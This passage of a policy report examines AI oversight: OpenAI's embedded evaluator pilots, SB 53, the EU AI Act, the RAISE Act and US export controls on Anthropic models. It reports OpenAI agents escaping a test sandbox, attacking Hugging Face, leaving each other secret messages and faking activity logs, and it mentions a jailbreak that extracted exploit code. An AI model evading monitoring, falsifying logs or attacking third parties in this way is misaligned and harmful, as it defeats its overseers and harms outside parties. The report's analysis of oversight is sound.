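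The October assessment still reached people outside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the assessment had raised concern about how close leading developers were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman had also promised employee-like access in September, and Korbak and colleagues, the three dismissed employees, had urged OpenAI to keep that promise. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November was narrower. OpenAI signed agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers; the nonprofit research lab Transluce; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models.

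| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and monitoring records | The public, in two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's own checks may have missed | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | The public |
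| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | The public, for released models only, and the Safety and Security Committee in full |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Model internals | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

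Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's staff will work on site for six weeks from early December, and it and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. METR can set its own priorities within a single training run, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to let it also test the company's monitoring.

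Charnock and colleagues recommended continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilots are too short for that, and an evaluator who finds problems but leaves after six weeks can't check whether the company fixed them. A trial can reasonably start small, though, and OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

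This rule weakens the programme where OpenAI's history suggests the company most needs help. Murati and Sutskever warned the directors about Altman in secret in 2023 because they feared the consequences. If an employee took a similar warning to Apollo today, the company would hear about the conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

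**Conflicts of interest.** Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for conflicts of interest and security problems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its rules. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods mainly to protect a developer's secrets. Such periods could also discourage evaluators from being lenient towards a company they hope to join.

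Goodfire is the least independent of the four in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but is closer to technical help than to oversight.

OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information. Apollo's terms rule out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable, and both evaluators can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI can also ask for publication to be delayed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals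 could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about deception, especially if the company releases the model in the meantime.

Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would not learn what Transluce found in a model like the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Reports to the committee, the public and the government

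OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would learn of such a finding because it receives Transluce's unredacted report. This gives the committee a formal source of evidence that management does not edit. Disputes over access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If a dispute remains unresolved, Transluce can take its concerns to the committee directly.

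The committee will therefore be able to compare an outsider's account with what OpenAI's staff have told it. But the outsider will report on the quality of the company's tests after several weeks of work, and will not alert the committee on the day a model escapes a closed environment. To provide that alert, an evaluator would need OpenAI to give it live monitoring data and a way to contact directors at any hour.

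METR's work at Anthropic is aimed mainly at the public. In its announcement, Anthropic describes evaluators as a way to be publicly accountable without publishing its secrets. Charnock and colleagues recommended that evaluators also take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to a government agency if nobody inside the company deals with them.

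Transluce's published terms do not provide for reporting to a government. A regulator would normally see its findings when the public did, in the same redacted form.

### What the White House accord adds

In the White House accord of September, AI companies jointly promised to accept outside scrutiny. Anthropic describes this as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", wording that covers anything from a full audit of a company's safety controls to a short study of a few models.

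OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz found this plausible. If so, a company can satisfy the accord with pilots whose scope it negotiated itself. METR, one of the four assessors, wrote in an older post about its role that it had "not intended to claim to have audited anything".

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Besides the internal team and the auditor, each company is to produce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, which is also the target date for its board committee to meet and review compliance. Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

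Under these deadlines, an auditor could start work a month before the company has written the standards the auditor is supposed to check. Because each company sets its own standards, one with lenient standards could pass an honest audit.

Each company hires its own auditor, so it presumably chooses and pays the auditor too. The published deadlines do not require the board committee to choose the auditor, which would at least keep that decision from the managers whose work the auditor examines. A company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty under the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, outsiders might not notice a breach if the auditor's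 report stayed private.

### How the law protects a financial auditor

An audit can still be useful when the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for audits of their accounts. American law deals with the conflict of interest by limiting how companies can use that choice. Congress tightened the rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning more from other work for Enron than from the audit.

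A listed American company must have an annual audit. A committee of independent directors, not management, hires the auditor and sets the fee. The auditor cannot own the client's shares or sell it certain other services, and the partner in charge has to change every five years. A public oversight board sets the auditing standards and inspects the audit firms. It is illegal for a company's officers to mislead the auditor.

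The law also requires an auditor who finds signs of illegal conduct to make sure the audit committee knows. If the conduct has a material effect on the accounts and managers fail to deal with it, the auditor must report to the full board, which has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that regulates stock markets. If the board doesn't, the auditor must resign or send its report to the agency within another business day. A company that changes auditors must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. The departing auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's explanation.

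Embedded evaluators have only a few voluntary substitutes for these protections. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused, and will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators. But no comparable general rule requires a developer to explain why it dismissed an evaluator, or an evaluator to tell a government agency about a danger that management has ignored.

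Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory, though developers still hire the auditors. Charnock and colleagues report that the state's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law, including its requirements on their safety frameworks.

Financial auditing would be hard to copy in full. Accountants have detailed, widely accepted rules about what counts as revenue or a loss. AI evaluators have nothing comparable, so a law could require them to be independent long before anyone could settle the standard they should apply. Even with good standards, an audit can miss important problems. The accounting firm KPMG approved Silicon Valley Bank's accounts two weeks before the bank failed.

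### Does revocable access make evaluators cautious?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it had too few staff, it was not truly independent, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had (Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

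An evaluator admitted by agreement has a reason to be careful about criticising the company. Its staff need access to do research they consider important, and a hostile report might lead the company to invite someone else next time. They may not notice the effect on their judgement, and might give the company the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear, as it often is.

METR's record provides some evidence against this. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Five months later Anthropic gave METR much more access, so the public criticism evidently did not end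 the relationship.

That review was a fairly mild test, however, because METR agreed from other evidence that the risk was very low, and the review did not block a product. Nobody knows how a developer would treat an evaluator that publicly called for it to withdraw a profitable model. Apollo and Transluce have not yet published results from their pilots.

Supporters of embedded evaluation can reply that these outsiders see more than any regulator now does, and they are probably right about access. No government agency is known to keep inspectors permanently inside a leading AI developer, although bills in Congress would place some there. METR's six staff can use Anthropic's internal systems and publish their conclusions, whereas the supervisors who wrote to Silicon Valley Bank's directors had to keep their warnings confidential.

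Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors fits how evaluators gather information much better than it fits their authority. Supervisors can order a bank to change, but evaluators can't order a developer to do anything. Their findings matter only if someone with power acts on them, such as a board committee, a regulator or a large customer. That is a reason to connect evaluators with such people rather than keep evaluators out until a law is ready. METR found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring during a three-week visit that no law required.

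Even without legislation, developers could make evaluators' access harder to withdraw. They could sign multi-year agreements, promise to explain any early termination publicly, and let independent directors choose the evaluators. The OpenAI Foundation could try to use its right of access under the California memorandum to bring in its own evaluators. Management would then find it much harder to dismiss those evaluators after an unwelcome report.

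## California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act also places duties on companies that offer the most capable models in Europe, and most leading developers have agreed to meet those duties by following a code of practice. Officials can enforce both laws, but much of what they enforce is what companies have written about their own practices.

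SB 53 was a compromise. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, had first written SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says SB 53 relies on companies to design the safeguards and disclose their evidence, because they have much of the technical expertise, and on government bodies to check their claims.

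### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control.

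The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside testing, internal use of models and internal governance, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill's July 2025 version, developers only had to describe "whether and how" they managed risks. They can also change the framework at any time, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

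| What the developer must provide | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed at least once a year | The public |
| Report on a new model, with summaries of the risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | By the time of release | The public |
| Report of a "critical safety incident" | Within 15 days of discovering it | California's Office of Emergency Services |
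| Warning of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, by suing. A court can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The violations are failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement about its safety practices, failing to report an incident and breaking its own framework. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law does not let any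 official block a release.

SB 53 may affect directors more than its fines suggest, because it prohibits large developers from ignoring their own frameworks. If directors disregarded a warning from the attorney general about a breach, shareholders would have the evidence of bad faith that they usually lack.

### Employees' warnings to the board

SB 53 also gives employees a way to get their concerns to directors. Large developers must have an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic danger or violations of the law. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. At OpenAI, "directors" would most naturally mean the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, isn't on that board, but he should see the reports too, because the attorney general's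 agreement with OpenAI entitles him to the safety material its directors receive.

But a quarterly deadline is slow. If a member of the OpenAI team that noticed agents on the internet in late May 2026 had used the channel that day, the company could have waited until late August to tell the directors, long after the attack on Hugging Face.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing a protected employee for taking a well-founded concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior at the company. If an employee proves that raising the concern contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

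SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualified. An engineer on a product team who notices something dangerous must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators. It would therefore be of limited use in a dispute like the one over the three safety staff OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, which was partly about contact with outside organisations.

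### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Altman said it was the first model to reach the High level for hacking under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that the framework required at that level. These were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group argued that OpenAI had broken the law, because SB 53 required large developers to follow their frameworks.

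OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that had both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on substitute measures.

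The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) gives the critics some further support, since it says the model can take on "long-running tasks". But the card also describes a user steering the model while it works, so the model could handle long tasks without being autonomous in OpenAI's sense.

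OpenAI's weakest point is that it explained the narrower reading in the safety report it published with the model, when it could have corrected the framework first. SB 53 would have allowed the change and required only a published justification. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law required so little.

A court would probably have had to decide what the framework meant. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar excuse for breaking the framework. An honest misreading therefore might not have protected OpenAI, but an ambiguous sentence in the framework might have, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely.

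The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Seven months later, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something that "some have claimed". The state did announce an investigation of OpenAI in August, but it was about the Hugging Face incident.

### Why OpenAI now has two frameworks

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its official framework under SB 53. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach and included practices that went beyond legal requirements. The new document therefore separates what the state can enforce from what OpenAI does voluntarily. If the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose today, OpenAI could argue that breaching the Preparedness Framework no longer breaks the law.

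Not For Private Gain called the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one and listed four main differences.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping development | OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards | OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but no risk tier expressly requires it to halt development |
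| Outside testing | OpenAI works with outsiders to test models and safeguards when it decides that a release warrants this and good testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
| Safety Advisory Group | Decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient, then advises management | Makes recommendations that inform OpenAI's justification for accepting a risk |
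| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight |

The first and last differences matter most. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and the most active one was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that models get around oversight. OpenAI's new framework covers only that risk, so it may be narrower than legislators intended.

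Both frameworks let OpenAI decide on outside testing, so they differ less on this point than the critics suggest. The new framework is also broader in some respects. It covers harms that kill more than 50 people, whereas the Preparedness Framework focuses on thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The new framework also adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks OpenAI assesses, although the company describes most of its work on them as exploratory.

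OpenAI's decision is understandable, because a separate legal document lets the company keep more ambitious rules elsewhere without risking a fine for breaking them. OpenAI continued to use the Preparedness Framework, for instance when it paused some work on its Astra model in August. So far, the public's loss of a means of enforcement is clearer than any change in OpenAI's conduct. Some enforcement remains, because SB 53 still forbids OpenAI to mislead people about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever framework it is describing.

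OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a modest role in the new framework. The company's legal department oversees changes, and staff present the important ones to the committee "for oversight", but the framework does not require staff to wait for the committee's approval.

### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market before that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

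The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and question the company. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

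The Act describes the duties in a few sentences. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

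Signers of the code give the AI Office their full safety frameworks and a report on each new model, normally by the time they release the model, so the Office can read material that the public never sees. The code requires independent outside testing of most new systemic-risk models unless the developer cannot find qualified testers. That is firmer than the "may solicit" in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. However, OpenAI describes that document as a public summary of its European framework, and the version it sent to the AI Office may contain a stronger promise.

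### How the Code of Practice shapes board oversight

Unlike most AI rules, the code deals directly with a company's board. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, which they can give to a committee of the "management body in its supervisory function", such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. The quoted phrase comes from European company law, which distinguishes directors who supervise a company from executives who run it.

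The code also covers how such a committee gets its information. To be presumed to comply, a large company should give the job of monitoring risk to one executive who does not also run research or product development. Another person, such as the head of internal audit, should check whether the system works and report to the overseers. Silicon Valley Bank had a similar arrangement on paper, but it had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed. The code partly guards against this problem by requiring companies to give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

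It doesn't require developers to give the committee a veto over releases. A developer could comply by having a committee that only reads reports and asks questions, which is much less than OpenAI's committee can do.

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that offers its models in the EU, oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". OpenAI's American critics have barely discussed this arrangement, which gives the AI Office a company within its own jurisdiction to deal with. But OpenAI develops its models in the United States, and the framework does not explain what the Irish directors could do if they disagreed with a decision made there. The framework mentions the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, only as a body that is told about changes to the document. Unless the two groups share information, the power to act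 could rest with a different group from the one that answers to the European regulator.

### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack

At a hearing of the State Assembly on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

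- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and not during a test designed to provoke such deception.

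Nobody died or was injured, so only the clause on deception could have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that the exception for tests covered the attack, but this isn't obvious from the statute. OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI, yet the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state could have argued that this was deception and that the exception didn't cover it. It would still have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That is a matter of judgement, and the developer is the first to make it, when deciding whether to report.

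The incident showed a consequence of legislators' 2025 decision to limit some incident categories to events that cause actual harm. Near misses are often the most useful events for a regulator to learn about, because they reveal weaknesses before anyone is hurt. Mission Local reported that SB 53 also did not cover incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

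Even a required report would have stayed secret at first. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only anonymous, combined information once a year, starting in January 2027.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It might not have covered agents' earlier actions inside OpenAI's own systems, such as gaining administrator access to a server in June, although those actions could have served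 as a warning.

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that it was never meant to cover everything. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* credits the law with addressing demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones and leaving room for experiment. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said that not every cybersecurity incident at an AI company should be reportable. An office that received hundreds of minor reports might well miss an important one. But models that break out of a closed test and attack another company are a demonstrated risk, so the argument for a narrow law also supports adding them to it.

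It is unclear whether OpenAI told the European AI Office. A spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED's account doesn't name them. Under the Code of Practice, signers should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's involvement, which OpenAI learned of on 20 July. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. This may have excluded the prototype, but the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, three weeks after the attack, although it could have asked for information informally before then.

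### The attorney general sues under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did act on the incident, but mainly under other laws. He opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reports that he sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

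The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs the community. It does not cite SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed their safeguards and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these claims yet, and OpenAI can point out that it published much of the evidence itself.

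California relied on broad laws that long predate frontier AI because SB 53, its specialised law, did not fit the case. Under the older laws, Bonta is asking for an injunction, a court order that could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its safety rules, but the legislature expressly kept other legal remedies available when it passed the law.

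Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee safety is now a defendant in a case about poor oversight. The lawsuit could make the Foundation's directors more demanding, but it could also make them and their lawyers more careful about what they write down.

### New York's RAISE Act

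New York's RAISE Act, written by the state assemblyman Alex Bores, resembles SB 53 but is stricter in a few places. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and so has experience of examining companies from the inside. Because New York borrowed many of California's definitions, its law may have the same gap that excluded the Hugging Face attack. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have now enacted laws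 on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Regulators' limited staff and their power to compel

Regulators have far fewer AI specialists than the companies they oversee. The EU's AI Office had roughly 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on research funding and industrial policy. OpenAI alone has about 200 people working on safety. In California, the emergency management agency receives incident reports and the attorney general's office brings cases. Attorney General Rob Bonta has said he is "beefing up" his office's expertise through an AI oversight programme (The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*).

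Experts also move between the government and AI companies. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report about carrying out SB 53, one now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Such moves help each side understand the other better, but the companies can usually pay more.

Regulators that are short of staff depend on what companies send them, as the Federal Aviation Administration depended on Boeing. SB 53 does not provide for inspectors, so the state will rarely know whether a company has left something out of a report. The AI Office can test models itself, but it would need to know which model to examine and have staff who could do the testing. Neither law requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model. If a developer released a model despite a failed test, California could seek a fine months later, while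 the Commission could order the model off the European market after an investigation.

These weaknesses are serious, but only a public authority can force a company to answer. After the attack, OpenAI admitted outside investigators, but they had to accept its limits on what they could examine. Bonta did not need OpenAI's agreement to issue a subpoena, and a court can penalize a company that defies one. He also answers to California's voters, including people who have never used OpenAI's products but could still be harmed if its safeguards fail.

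Legal compulsion could also reveal more about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, as Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit did. If Bonta's case survives OpenAI's early objections, his lawyers will be able to demand internal messages and question directors. An obvious question is when the committee first heard that agents had reached the internet.

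## The US government's control over model releases in 2026

SB 53 gives California no power to block a model. In June 2026, however, the US government caused a developer to withdraw two models within hours, although Congress had passed no law requiring a licence to release them. The policy analyst Adam Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system, meaning that in practice developers now wait for the government's agreement.

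### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

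The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and the government helps choose those partners. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

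The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance. The administration had little choice, because, as the law journal Just Security pointed out, imposing such a requirement would have needed either an existing statute, which the order did not cite, or a new one from Congress. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that thought a review unfair could not sue on the basis of it.

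### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

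The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

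The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

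Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but its account is specific, and Amazon and the government had the report and could have contradicted it. The government still had some reason for alarm, because only safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. After seeing one harmless bypass, officials might reasonably have worried that a more harmful one was possible.

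On 26 June the department let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of "diversion risks" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models, dedicated staff and computing power for testing.

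### Is using a model an export?

The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

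The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export, since the user gets an answer but never the model's weights or code. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export law. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

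According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department would likely reply that competitors can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, but this argument is weak. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished software, even though programmers can work backwards from it to its source code. Rozenshtein thought the order had a plausible legal basis, because some answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a hacking tool. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers.

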